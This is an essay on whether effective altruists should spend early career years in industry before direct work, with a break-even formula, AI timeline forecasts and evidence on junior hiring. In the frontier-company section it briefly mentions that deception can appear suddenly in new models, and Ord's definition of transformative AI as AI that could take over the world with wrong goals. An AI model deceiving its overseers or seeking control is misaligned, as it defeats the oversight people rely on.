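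Moss had interviewed members for a research project, and his impressions suggest that ties do matter for some of them. In the comments on Savoie's post, he distinguished people who had always held these values from people who joined because their friends had. He thought those who joined through friends were much more vulnerable once their social circle changed, and that this explained many of the cases he had seen. Surprisingly, the people who joined through friends often held senior posts at effective altruist organisations, while many of those who had always held the values worked alone. If Moss is right, a senior post does not guarantee that someone would stay committed after moving to a bank.

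In 1964, the Freedom Summer campaign recruited volunteers to register Black voters in Mississippi, and some of those it accepted never went. *Retention in EA* reports that 48% of the volunteers were active in a social movement 20 years later, compared with 33% of the no-shows. Both groups had wanted to go, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of doing the work. The experience and the friendships may have kept the volunteers involved. However, the no-shows may have been less committed from the start, and a dangerous summer in Mississippi is very different from a first job at a charity.

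### What might help people return?

Bloom considered value drift a risk worth taking, and thought people could reduce it by keeping social ties to the community. This is sensible advice, but nobody has tested it on people in industry, and it may be harder to follow than it sounds. One of Savoie's readers described a vicious circle in which people who have done little lately feel like impostors at events and stop going, which weakens their friendships and then their motivation. The same reader found commenting on a forum easier, because it felt useful even when they had done little else.

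Friends in direct work also need to keep in touch with people who have left it. One mother said that after she had a baby, others in the community assumed she no longer cared about having a high impact. She worried that this assumption could be self-fulfilling, since people often pass on opportunities informally. Former colleagues might also assume that someone at an ordinary company has lost interest, and so not tell them about opportunities.

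Small donations are another way to stay involved. Savoie suggested setting up automatic payments or using a donor-advised fund, an account whose money can only go to charity. Automatic payments keep the donations going, but they may do little for the donor's motivation because they require no thought. A person who chooses where to give each year has a reason to keep reading about the problem. The best evidence for starting small comes from Whitfield, who found that people who tried a temporary pledge before taking the 10% pledge were much more likely than the average pledger to keep the 10% pledge. The trial may have built a habit, but it may equally have screened out people who would not have kept the full pledge.

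Workplace groups make it easier to stay in contact without changing cities or jobs. A commenter on the post by West and McCurdy mentioned a network for effective altruists in consulting, with members at several major firms. She thought it could bring together people who were earning to learn and create some social pressure to follow through. High Impact Professionals, an organisation for experienced professionals, estimates that it supported more than 50 moves into high-impact careers in 2025. People do make the move after years elsewhere, but the estimate is the organisation's own, and it doesn't show how many others tried or how many would have moved without help.

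West and McCurdy suggested a more formal remedy in 2023, the Earn to Learn Pledge, because they thought many people with vague plans to learn in industry drifted away. People taking the pledge might promise to spend at least one day a year updating their career plan and to apply for a set number of high-impact jobs each year, even if they expected rejection. An online dashboard would track whether they kept these promises and send reminders. West and McCurdy had thought about the idea for around 15 minutes and said they were unlikely to carry it out themselves. They suggested that someone else could start with a simple online form, but nobody appears to have done so.

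Similar ideas have had little visible success. *Half baked idea*, a 2023 forum post, proposed a "pivot pledge" for people willing to change jobs if something much better came up, but acknowledged that the promise was vague and might be too easy to make. Effective Altruism Denmark's *be the first person to take the better career pledge* set a target of five to ten pledgers by January 2025, before building the project into a separate organisation. No public evidence shows whether it met that target.

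Most people who promise to give 10% for life aren't recording donations five years later, so expectations for any such pledge should probably be modest. An annual application would probably help more than an annual review of one's plans. A review can easily end in "not yet", whereas an application can lead to an interview or an offer that the person would have to turn down to stay in industry. Applying also shows whether employers think the person is ready. However, organisations that already receive hundreds of applications would have to read more from people who don't expect to get the job. One or two serious applications a year would be enough.

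Neither kind of pledge solves the problem of money. Someone worried about it could find out what their likely direct work job pays and keep their regular spending below that, especially before taking on a mortgage. A raise then adds to their savings without making the return to direct work harder to afford.

Savoie favoured stronger commitments, advising people to gain experience at nonprofits or to take qualifications that make it harder to work elsewhere, such as a degree in development economics instead of general economics. This conflicts with earning to skill, because the broad skills that make an industry job useful preparation for many causes also give people good reasons to stay in industry.

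Several readers disliked restricting one's future self. One gave the example of someone who thinks a plan is very good and, three years later, thinks it isn't. Without further details, the later judgement is more likely to be right, because the person has learned more. This argument is weaker when the person's circumstances have changed but their evidence hasn't, as with Alice. Still, it favours commitments that make people look at the alternatives regularly over ones that punish them for deciding to stay.

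## When does the detour beat going straight into direct work?

Someone who spends two years in industry gives up two years of direct work in the hope of doing better work afterwards. Whether this increases their total impact depends on how much they would have achieved as a beginner, how much the job improves their later work, how likely they are to return to direct work, and how many working years they then have left. A short formula combines these four factors.

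### The break-even boost

Suppose a person's work can make a large difference for the next T years. If they start direct work at once, they are a beginner for the first s years, each worth v, and a full contributor for the remaining years, each worth 1. Their total is vs + T − s.

If they take the detour, they contribute nothing directly during their s years in industry. They then do direct work for T − s years, each worth 1 + b, where b is the boost from industry. Because they might not come back, this total is multiplied by p, the chance that they end up in direct work after industry divided by the chance that they would have stayed in direct work if they had started there.

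The two paths are equally good when p(1 + b)(T − s) = vs + T − s. Solving for b gives the break-even boost:

b = (vs + T − s) / (p(T − s)) − 1

In the simplest case, beginners are as useful as anyone else (v = 1), everyone comes back (p = 1) and the detour lasts a year. With a five-year horizon, the break-even boost is then 5/4 − 1, or 25%. 80,000 Hours gives the example of someone who spends one year becoming 30% more productive for the next four, and so does 5.2 years' worth of work instead of 5.

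Benjamin Todd uses a smaller number in *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. He says that a person who spends a year becoming 20% more productive would recoup it "after roughly four or five years", so the year is worthwhile even with a five-year horizon. By the formula, it falls just short, because four years at 1.2 produce 4.8 normal years of work, compared with 5 for going straight into direct work. Breaking even takes a fifth year of better work, or six years in all. But Todd's conclusion does hold if the first year of direct work would have been worth less than 80% of a normal year, as it probably would be for most beginners.

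A more realistic case is a two-year job, a beginner who is half as useful as a full contributor (v = 0.5), and a relative chance of returning of 90% (p = 0.9). The last number is a guess, since nobody has counted how many people return. The table shows the boost needed in this case, and what happens if one of the assumptions changes:

| Time horizon | v = 0.5, p = 0.9 | Beginner as useful as anyone (v = 1) | Lower chance of returning (p = 0.7) |
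|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 122% | 233% | 186% |
| 5 years | 48% | 85% | 90% |
| 10 years | 25% | 39% | 61% |
| 30 years | 15% | 19% | 48% |

With a three-year horizon, the person has only one year left after the job, and would have to do the work of more than two people in that year for the detour to beat going straight into direct work. If the horizon is two years or less, no boost is large enough.

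The lost years matter less over a longer career, but the risk of never returning to direct work matters just as much. However long the career, the boost from the detour has to be more than 1/p − 1, where p is the chance of returning. That is 11% when p is 0.9 and 43% when it is 0.7. A graduate who expects a normal 40-year career should therefore worry less about losing two years than about never returning.

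### How large is a realistic boost?

The boost includes only the improvement a person would not have made in direct work anyway. 80,000 Hours cites American survey data in which earnings grew by about 6.5% a year between ages 18 and 24, 3.3% between 25 and 34, 1.9% between 35 and 44, and hardly at all after that. For people with a bachelor's degree, earnings grew by 9.2% a year between 18 and 24.

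Two years of growth at these rates add about 19% for a new graduate and 7% for someone in their late twenties. If earnings are a fair measure of productivity, a graduate who would have improved by 9.2% a year in direct work has to improve by about 22% a year in industry to be 25% ahead after two years. They might improve that fast in a first job under an excellent mentor, but they won't in an average one. People also lose some of what they learn when they change to a different kind of work.

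Likewise, a more senior role at a nonprofit justifies a detour through Deloitte only if it is above the one the graduate would have reached at the nonprofit by then anyway. Suppose the nonprofit usually promotes analysts to senior analyst after two years. A graduate who joins as a senior analyst after two years at Deloitte has only kept pace, and the nonprofit has gone without their work for that time. If they join as the head of a small team, a job most staff reach after five years, they are ahead.

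They may not stay ahead, though. With a ten-year horizon and the assumptions above, the detour has to add two years' worth of work in total. A 25% boost does this if it lasts for all eight remaining years. If the graduate's colleagues catch up steadily over five years, the boost has to start at 80%. They are quite likely to catch up, since earnings grow more slowly as people approach their peak.

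A returning worker also has to learn about the field. If they contribute nothing for the first six months back, the boost they need afterwards rises from 25% to 33% with a ten-year horizon, and from 48% to 78% with a five-year one.

Richard Ngo's 2019 guesses are more favourable to the detour. He thought that a new graduate typically takes between six months and two years to become worth more to their employer than the resources they use, mainly other people's time. If a beginner adds nothing until then and works as a full contributor afterwards, v is between 0 and 0.75 over two years. With a five-year horizon, the break-even boost is then between 11% and 67%. The break-even boost therefore depends heavily on how useful beginners are, and Ngo described his own guess as very uninformed.

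He also thought that outside experience could plausibly make someone more than ten times as valuable in direct work as they were as a new graduate, though he was very unsure. But the boost in the formula is relative to how valuable the person would have become by spending the same years in direct work. If outside experience would make them ten times as valuable and direct work eight times, the boost is 25%.

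Todd similarly says in a May 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast that someone who has spent ten years working their way up in government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a fresh graduate. But many people in government are already doing direct work on AI policy, so his example supports starting in policy early at least as much as it supports working at a software company first.

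The largest boosts probably come from training that opens a path someone couldn't otherwise take. Todd mentions people who retrained in machine learning, or who moved into policy within a year and then had much more impact. 80,000 Hours also notes that American college graduates earn around 50% more than people who only finished high school. But the economist Bryan Caplan found that the final year of college raises earnings by about 30%, compared with 6% for each earlier year, which suggests that employers pay partly for the diploma and not only for skill.

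A famous employer's name can help in the same way, by getting someone hired ahead of an equally able applicant. This benefits the person hired but doesn't help solve the problem they want to work on.

None of these figures directly measures the boost from an industry job, but the earnings data suggest that a typical two-year job gives a boost of well under 25%. Someone who expects more should have a reason, such as that their mentor is unusually good or that the direct work on offer would teach them very little.

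### How long is the time horizon?

In most fields, a 22-year-old can expect to use a new skill for about 40 years. 80,000 Hours thinks the best opportunities in global health and climate change are disappearing, but slowly enough that a person could easily justify a decade of preparation if the world stays fairly normal. The time available may be much shorter for AI safety and any other work that advanced AI could transform.

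Todd stresses that the horizon is the time until a person's work matters most, not the time until artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual job as well as people. He expects the most important years for AI to be those just before and after AGI arrives. If the change is slow, there could still be plenty to do 10 or 15 years afterwards. He therefore thinks everyone should plan for at least five to ten years, which means a break-even boost of between 48% and 25% on the assumptions above.

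He plans around three scenarios:

- AI companies automate AI research within one to four years. The resulting systems speed up research further, and AGI follows by about 2030.
- Shortages of computer chips and other bottlenecks delay automated research until the early 2030s, and very powerful systems arrive later that decade.
- Current methods stop improving or become too expensive, and progress stalls, perhaps for decades. Todd thinks this is looking increasingly unlikely.

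Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, argues for something close to the first scenario in *Automating AI Research* (2026). He estimates at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement. He points to how quickly AI has improved at the component tasks. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model must make a small training program run faster. A person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026.

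Clark doesn't think AI can invent radical new ideas yet. But he argues that most AI research consists of scaling up a system, finding what breaks and fixing it, which takes more persistence than inspiration.

Some timelines have become shorter still. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They count AI researchers as superhuman if a company would rather rely on them alone than on the best human team without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their main reason was the evaluator METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI.

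Three days later, Jurkovic (2026) concluded in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* that most non-technical people in AI safety are doing work whose benefits will come too late. Jurkovic thinks they should instead try to bring about a pause or a sharp slowdown within 6 to 12 months, for example by persuading AI companies or lobbying the Californian government. Anyone who fully accepts this should not start a two-year industry job, because the years that matter would be over before they finished it.

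Some forecasts are much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May in which the median expert expected AGI in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, said 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives this century, which both groups thought 80% likely. If the horizon ended in 2050, the break-even boost would fall to about 16%.

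These forecasts conflict less than the dates suggest. The survey question was about AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AI could take over AI research years before it meets that standard. The panel also answered six months before the METR estimate.

Forecasters' recent record is another reason to doubt late dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, but experts underestimated it too. In 2025, Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous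 open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

However, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth. Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who works on AI governance, compared a newly built superintelligent system to a brilliant graduate who has never had a job. It might need six months to 20 years, depending on the occupation, to perform like a senior professional. If so, human experience could remain useful for some time after AI becomes extremely capable. But this would not help someone whose work must be finished before such a system exists, as much AI safety research must.

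Forecasts also change often enough that any single estimate is a weak basis for a two-year plan. Nearly all the forecasters covered in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* moved their dates later or kept them the same during 2025, but all those who revised their forecasts between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord advises people to plan for a wide range of dates for the arrival of transformative AI instead of picking one. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the speed of scientific progress. His median forecast is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

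He applies this to writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He thinks transformative AI has a one in five chance of arriving before then, so the book keeps about 80% of its value. Since a person's best option is often several times better than their second best, losing a fifth of its value may not change the decision. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time once they take AI into account. His examples include a PhD, a major career change and working one's way up in a large organisation.

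The same reasoning supports the detour less strongly than it supports the book. Ord's argument works for projects with a very big payoff, whereas two years in industry probably make someone somewhat better at work they could have done anyway. A 20% chance of being too late can easily outweigh that modest boost.

### Is it better to prepare early and work later?

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) asked whether an hour of work is worth more now or closer to the danger. One reason to wait is that distant problems are hard to see clearly, so someone who spends ten years on a particular approach to AI safety may find that it was the wrong one, or that other researchers would have done the work anyway.

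He gave four reasons to do some kinds of work early. Changing a movement's direction helps more before people have gone far the wrong way. Improving one's abilities early leaves more years to use them. Recruiting people or raising money can produce growth that builds on itself. And some research has to happen in stages, so it can't all wait until the end, though he was least sure of this reason.

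Ord concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on direction, self-improvement and growth, and do more of the specialist research later. Research done too early might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or direction might have ten times as much. This supports earning to skill, provided the skills last and apply to many problems.

But he wrote when the danger seemed far away. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading researchers in the group. He concluded that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years off. His current median of 2038 for transformative AI is close to the earlier of those dates, but now only 12 years away. It is also much clearer which systems will need to be safe. By his own reasoning, it is now largely time for specialist work. A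 new graduate can still gain from self-improvement, but has fewer years to use it.

Two of the 2014 replies hold up well. One reader pointed out that if the amount of AI safety work was going to grow, each person working early would do a larger share of the total. Ord now makes a similar point. He expects AI safety to be less neglected later, and thinks this sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late. Another reader argued that concrete research teaches people things that general thinking can't, so direct work can itself be a form of self-improvement.

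Todd's experience since then also favours starting early. He says that in about 2016, 80,000 Hours urged people to work on AI, and that those who did are now often high up in the main nonprofits, safety teams and governments. He "almost" wishes he had followed the advice more himself. But his examples are people who stayed and succeeded, and they joined a tiny field that then grew enormously. Someone who joins in 2027 can't count on the same growth.

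On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Todd describes the choice as a balance between two trends. A young person's ability to help rises each year, while the value of each unit of help falls as more people join the field. The best year to aim for is the one in which ability multiplied by value is highest, which comes when ability is growing at the same percentage rate as value is falling. Todd puts this more loosely, as the year when the two curves cross. If value falls by 5% a year, a graduate whose ability grows by 9% a year has their best year ahead of them, while one whose ability grows by 3% has already passed it.

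Todd concludes that younger people should generally prepare for his middle scenario and that established people can focus on the short one. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle where a young person should prepare. A graduate who wants to be most useful in 2034 could prepare in industry, in a government department or on a safety team.

### How should someone weigh several possible horizons?

In this example, a graduate gives a 30% chance to a horizon of 3 years, 40% to 10 years and 30% to 30 years. The detour lasts two years and gives a 25% boost, with v at 0.5 and p at 0.9 as before. The table shows how much work the graduate does on each path. The last two columns divide that amount by the length of the horizon, so a full contributor who worked throughout would score 1.

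| Horizon | Chance | Direct work: total | Detour: total | Direct work: per year | Detour: per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 30% | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| 10 years | 40% | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 30 years | 30% | 29.0 | 31.5 | 0.97 | 1.05 |
| Expected value | | 12.9 | 13.4 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

If every year of work counts equally, the detour scores 13.4 and going straight into direct work scores 12.9. If each scenario has the same total stakes, the detour scores lower, at 0.79 compared with 0.85, even though the graduate's beliefs about AI are the same.

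The results differ because the 30-year scenario gets a different weight in each. If every year counts equally, that scenario provides about two-thirds of the expected value because it contains the most years. If each scenario has the same total value instead, a year in the 3-year scenario is worth ten times as much as a year in the 30-year one. Losing two of those three years then gives up most of that scenario's value, and a small advantage spread over decades can't make up for it.

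80,000 Hours suggests averaging one's horizons across scenarios, while giving more weight to the most crucial years. A plain average for this graduate is 13.9 years, which gives a break-even boost of 20%. That is correct if every year counts equally. If the scenarios have equal stakes, the right figure is the harmonic mean, which gives short horizons more influence:

1 / (0.3/3 + 0.4/10 + 0.3/30) = 6.7 years

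The break-even boost is then 35%. So for this graduate, the detour is a good idea if the boost is above 35% and a bad idea if it is below 20%. Between 20% and 35%, it depends on how much weight they give each scenario.

The better method depends on the problem. Someone who works on global poverty helps different people every year, so it makes sense to count each year equally. AI safety is more like preparing for a single event. 80,000 Hours notes that for research on aligning AI with human intentions, the total amount done before AGI matters most. If AGI is 30 years away, far more people will contribute, and one person's year will be a smaller share of the work. Equal stakes are therefore a better starting point for AI safety, and they make the detour harder to justify.

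Some people would give the short scenario extra weight because AI would then arrive when society is least prepared, but a graduate may be able to do very little in that scenario. Todd's example is a student who has just started college and might not have graduated by 2029. If the stakes are equal across scenarios, the detour wins after all when a beginner's year is worth less than about 0.29 of a full contributor's.

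Ord told Wiblin that the community as a whole should prepare for early and late dates, with different people specialising in each. He rejects advising everyone to work only on projects that pay off within a year or two. An individual therefore doesn't have to be useful in every scenario. A graduate with little to offer in 2027 could reasonably prepare for the 2030s while experienced people work on the emergency. But it would be a mistake for all young people to do this, since some graduates can already do useful work.

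### What does the formula leave out?

The formula weights every year within the horizon equally. If each year's work is worth 10% less than the year before, because more people are entering the field, the break-even boost for a ten-year horizon rises from 25% to 34%. If each year is worth 10% more, because the crucial decisions are getting closer, it falls to 20%. 80,000 Hours argues that people who communicate ideas or build a movement have more reason to start soon, because the people they persuade go on to persuade others.

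Replaceability can change the answer more, because an employer usually hires someone else when a graduate turns down a job. Suppose the runner-up for a popular job would do 80% as much as an ordinary full contributor. An ordinary contributor who takes the job then adds only 0.2 of a year's work each year, while someone 25% better adds 0.45. Being clearly better therefore matters more than starting early when many good people want the same job. If a post would otherwise stay empty, as some in AI safety do, the employer loses all the work the graduate would have done, and the original formula is about right.

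Someone in industry can also donate. If each year's donations do as much good as a fraction d of a full contributor's year, v − d replaces v in the break-even calculation. Yearly donations worth a quarter of a full contributor's year would reduce the break-even boost from 48% to 30% with a five-year horizon, and from 25% to 18% with a ten-year one. But donations achieve less where organisations have money but can't find staff. According to Qureshi, METR had around 30 potentially valuable projects but enough staff for only one or two per quarter.

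Finally, the formula assumes that the graduate has an offer of direct work, and many don't. Suppose someone without an offer has a 50% chance of eventually getting a direct job if they keep searching full time, and a 60% chance if they spend two years in industry first. Then p is 1.2. If they would otherwise have spent those two years searching, v is 0 and the break-even boost is −17%. The detour would be worthwhile even if it made them somewhat worse at direct work, because it makes them more likely to get a direct job. These chances are invented, and a graduate can't know their own without applying. They would learn more about which path to take from an offer or a series of rejections than from another month of studying AI forecasts.

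## Which job should one take, and when should one leave?

A graduate who decides to learn in industry first has to get hired, and AI may have made that harder. Economists disagree about how much of the recent fall in junior hiring AI has caused, but their evidence helps show which jobs are still worth looking for.

### Are there still jobs to learn in?

The best-known evidence on AI and young people's employment is a Stanford study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. It sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks AI could help with or take over. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in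 the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The losses came in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks themselves.

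These figures don't prove that AI is responsible. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT. They also employ more graduates, and adjusting for that narrows the gap between the most and least exposed groups from 18 percentage points to 9. The payroll sample may also exaggerate the pattern. Between 2022 and 2024 it showed a gap of about 13 points, compared with 2 in a large national survey. But *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found a similar decline in government records. Employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the most exposed industries over two and a half years, and interest rates could explain at most a quarter of the relative decline.

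*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of AI. It covered 5,414 firms that already stored their code on GitHub, which launched Copilot, an AI coding assistant, for companies in January 2023. Each firm reviewed its GitHub contract on a schedule fixed before Copilot existed. Buying Copilot was easier during a review, so firms with early reviews tended to adopt it sooner, for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

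Among firms that adopted Copilot because of this timing, technical hiring fell by 29% within a year, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, but hiring of experienced software engineers didn't fall, nor did hiring of engineers who look after systems and infrastructure. The data end in June 2025, before enterprise versions of more powerful coding agents such as Claude Code went on sale, so the effect may have grown since.

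By contrast, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. The researchers linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records up to December 2024. People who used chatbots earned about the same as comparable people who didn't, and the researchers could rule out an average difference of more than 2%. Early-career jobs in exposed occupations had declined, but the firms that adopted AI were not driving the decline. The two results are compatible because Humlum and Vestergaard studied early chatbots in jobs as varied as teaching and marketing, while Raymond and Dillon studied coding tools at large employers of programmers.

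The main rival explanation is remote work. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts. Jobs that AI can affect can usually also be done from home, and the apparent effect of AI often disappeared when the analysis included both factors. Junior hiring also began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released (*Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*). *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026), published on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, argues that firms hire fewer beginners because managers find it hard to train them at a distance. It attributes 64% of the recent rise in young graduates' unemployment to remote work.

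Researchers still disagree about what caused the decline in junior hiring. Peter Cappelli, a management professor, told Fortune (2026) that Lambert and Schindler had measured remote work only very indirectly. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis on payroll data, AI still predicted a fall in the share of new hires who were junior. Remote work also can't easily explain the Copilot result, because remote work has nothing to do with when a firm reviews its GitHub contract. But Raymond and Dillon themselves attribute at least half of the drop in technical hiring since 2022 to wider economic conditions.

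*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates as a whole in summer 2026. Their unemployment rate was 7.3%, compared with 6.3% in 2022 and 7.8% in 2024, according to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026). Unemployment can stay steady while junior programming jobs disappear, if graduates find other work. Employers surveyed by the National Association of Colleges and Employers expected to hire 5.6% more new graduates than the year before (*Outlook Brightens for College Class of 2026 Entry-Level Hiring*, 2026).

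Still, the job search can be long. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites data from the job site Indeed showing that 76% of applications for entry-level jobs came from people with at least three years' experience. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes Irene Chang, an engineering graduate who had sent about 450 applications in a year and got 19 interviews but no offers.

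A graduate therefore can't treat industry as a guaranteed fallback, and should apply for industry and direct jobs at the same time. Jobs that consist mostly of writing code to someone else's specification seem like the worst choice. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), when the work was complex, managers were about half a point less willing on a five-point scale to use AI instead of hiring a junior. A job in security, infrastructure or customer projects is more likely to exist in two years, and probably teaches more of the judgement that AI safety employers want.

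### Is a small growing firm better than a famous one?

80,000 Hours suggests looking at small, growing organisations before defaulting to Google or McKinsey, partly because promotion comes sooner. Its example starts with a firm that has one manager for every five juniors and isn't growing. Managers stay for nine years on average and juniors for three. During one junior's stay, a third of a management post therefore opens up for every five juniors:

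chance of promotion = (3/9) / 5 = 7%, or 1 in 15

If the firm doubles in size every three years, it also needs a second manager. Add a 25% chance that the existing manager moves up, and the sum becomes:

chance of promotion = (3/9 + 1 + 0.25) / 5 = 32%, or about 1 in 3

The second figure is slightly too high, because a firm that doubles also hires five more juniors, who may want the same posts. If they arrive steadily over the three years, the firm has 7.5 juniors on average and the chance is 21%. A graduate who thinks the firm is as likely to stay the same size as to double should expect a chance of about 14%, which is still twice the chance at the firm that isn't growing. If firms fill half their management posts from outside, all these chances halve.

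The chance of early promotion depends on a company's growth more than its size. A 30-person company that has stopped growing offers the same poor odds as a large one, while a fast-growing division of a large company may offer good ones. Early promotion is especially useful to someone planning to work in AI safety, where organisations struggle to find managers.

Employees at small firms do whatever needs doing, so they learn how several parts of an organisation work, and they can see more easily whether their efforts made any difference. 80,000 Hours thinks this work prepares people better than consulting does for founding or running a small project.

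But many small firms are chaotic, and some run out of money. They offer less formal training, and 80,000 Hours has advised people who learned faster with the stability and slower pace of a large organisation. Future employers also know roughly how hard it is to get into McKinsey, but they can learn little from seeing an unknown startup on a CV. In Arellano-Bover's Spanish data, workers whose first employer was larger also did better, although the typical small Spanish firm has little in common with a fast-growing startup.

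A graduate who has found a job under a good manager at a growing firm with paying customers should usually take it. Someone choosing between a famous company and a startup they know almost nothing about has a good reason to choose the famous company.

### What about startups that apply AI?

80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI* most strongly recommends learning to use AI to solve real problems, for example at a growing startup that builds products on existing AI models, because when machines take over part of a job, the remaining parts can become more valuable. After American banks installed cash machines, the average branch needed 13 tellers instead of 21. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the total number of tellers rose for two decades. Tellers spent more of their time talking to customers. Then online banking replaced much of that work too, and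 the number of tellers fell.

Suppose a startup sells hospitals an AI system that schedules surgeries. A new employee might sit with staff, discover that surgeons ignore the schedule because it leaves out cleaning time, and work out how to test the next version. Someone who later evaluates AI systems or runs operations at a safety organisation would use the same skills.

The teller example is also a warning, because AI that helps workers can later replace them. When 80,000 Hours wrote the article, AI could complete software tasks that took a person about an hour, and it can now complete much longer ones. Knowing the quirks of a particular tool will be of little use in two years, but being able to find out what people need and check whether a system provides it should stay useful for longer.

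These startups may not have many places for beginners, either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention early evidence that firms built around AI have smaller, more senior staffs. A graduate who can't get a job at one can still learn to apply AI at an ordinary company, where there may be less competition for that work.

### Should one learn at a frontier AI company?

The companies building the most advanced models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are a harder case. They are growing quickly, pay well and offer knowledge and projects that aren't available elsewhere. But their work may also bring the dangers of AI closer.

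In his interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Benjamin Todd said that these AI companies have some of the best teams for research on aligning and controlling AI, and can build the results into products. The host, Nathan Labenz, added that bad behaviour such as deception can appear suddenly in a new generation of models, so researchers with early access may notice it first. Labenz also described the argument that, if nobody is going to stop AI development, a few people inside each company who care about safety could matter a great deal at critical moments. He associated this argument with Redwood Research, an independent AI safety group. Todd thought the first few such people might do the most good, because they could take the easiest opportunities to reduce risk.

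Critics reply that even safety research can speed up AI. Labenz cited the training of models on people's ratings of their answers. Researchers saw this partly as a safety measure, but it also made the models far more useful and attracted more investment. Todd accepted that this happens, but was more frightened by the thought of fast progress without safety research. He also pointed out that Redwood has done important work from outside the companies.

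Todd thinks the disagreement depends largely on how likely people consider a catastrophe. Those who think alignment research has little hope of succeeding tend to want an indefinite pause, and see these jobs as useless or harmful. People are keener to improve the odds from inside if they think AI is coming anyway and will probably go well. Todd wants some people working towards a pause and others preparing for a world without one.

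However, most of the arguments in favour are about people who do safety work at these companies, which is already direct work. Someone who joins the sales team or makes training runs faster to build skill can't rely on those arguments, and has to weigh their own learning against any harm from faster AI. If each year in the job did a quarter as much harm as a full contributor does good in a year, then with a five-year horizon the break-even boost for a two-year job would rise from 48% to 67%. Nobody can measure that harm precisely. One person's effect may be small, since the company might have hired someone nearly as good, but it presumably offers such high pay because it thinks the best candidates make a difference.

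The job may also change the person's judgement about whether to stay. Todd noted that it is very convenient to conclude that the most impactful job is at a famous, fast-growing company that pays extremely well. People also become more like their colleagues, and their standards can slip gradually. Employees who hold shares also have a reason to want the company to grow quickly. Todd said that people who disagree with a company's mission tend to last only a couple of years, and that nearly everyone at OpenAI who was especially concerned about safety had left.

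He suggested judging a company by its decisions, such as whether it kept a commitment when that meant giving something up, rather than by its reputation among friends. He also recommended writing down in advance what would make one leave, and sharing this with friends who will speak frankly. A vague promise to leave "if things get bad" is much easier to reinterpret than a specific one, such as an engineer's promise to resign if the company releases a model that failed its own safety tests.

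A safety role at one of these companies can be an excellent job for someone who trusts the company's record and thinks working there helps. Other firms teach much the same skills in management, operations and ordinary engineering without the same risk. Anyone who believes that faster AI development is a serious danger should learn those skills at one of those firms.

### How can an outsider judge a workplace?

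As one of Bloom's commenters complained, companies rarely describe themselves honestly to applicants, but applicants have better sources. Former staff can speak more freely than current ones, especially if they worked in the same team within the last year or two. It is best to ask what happened, since people will politely call almost any employer "a great place to learn":

- What did you work on in your first six months, and who checked it?
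- When did your manager last tell you that you had done something badly?
- What had the last junior to be promoted actually done?
- Which tasks did juniors do themselves, and which did they give to AI?
- Who left the team while you were there, and where did they go?

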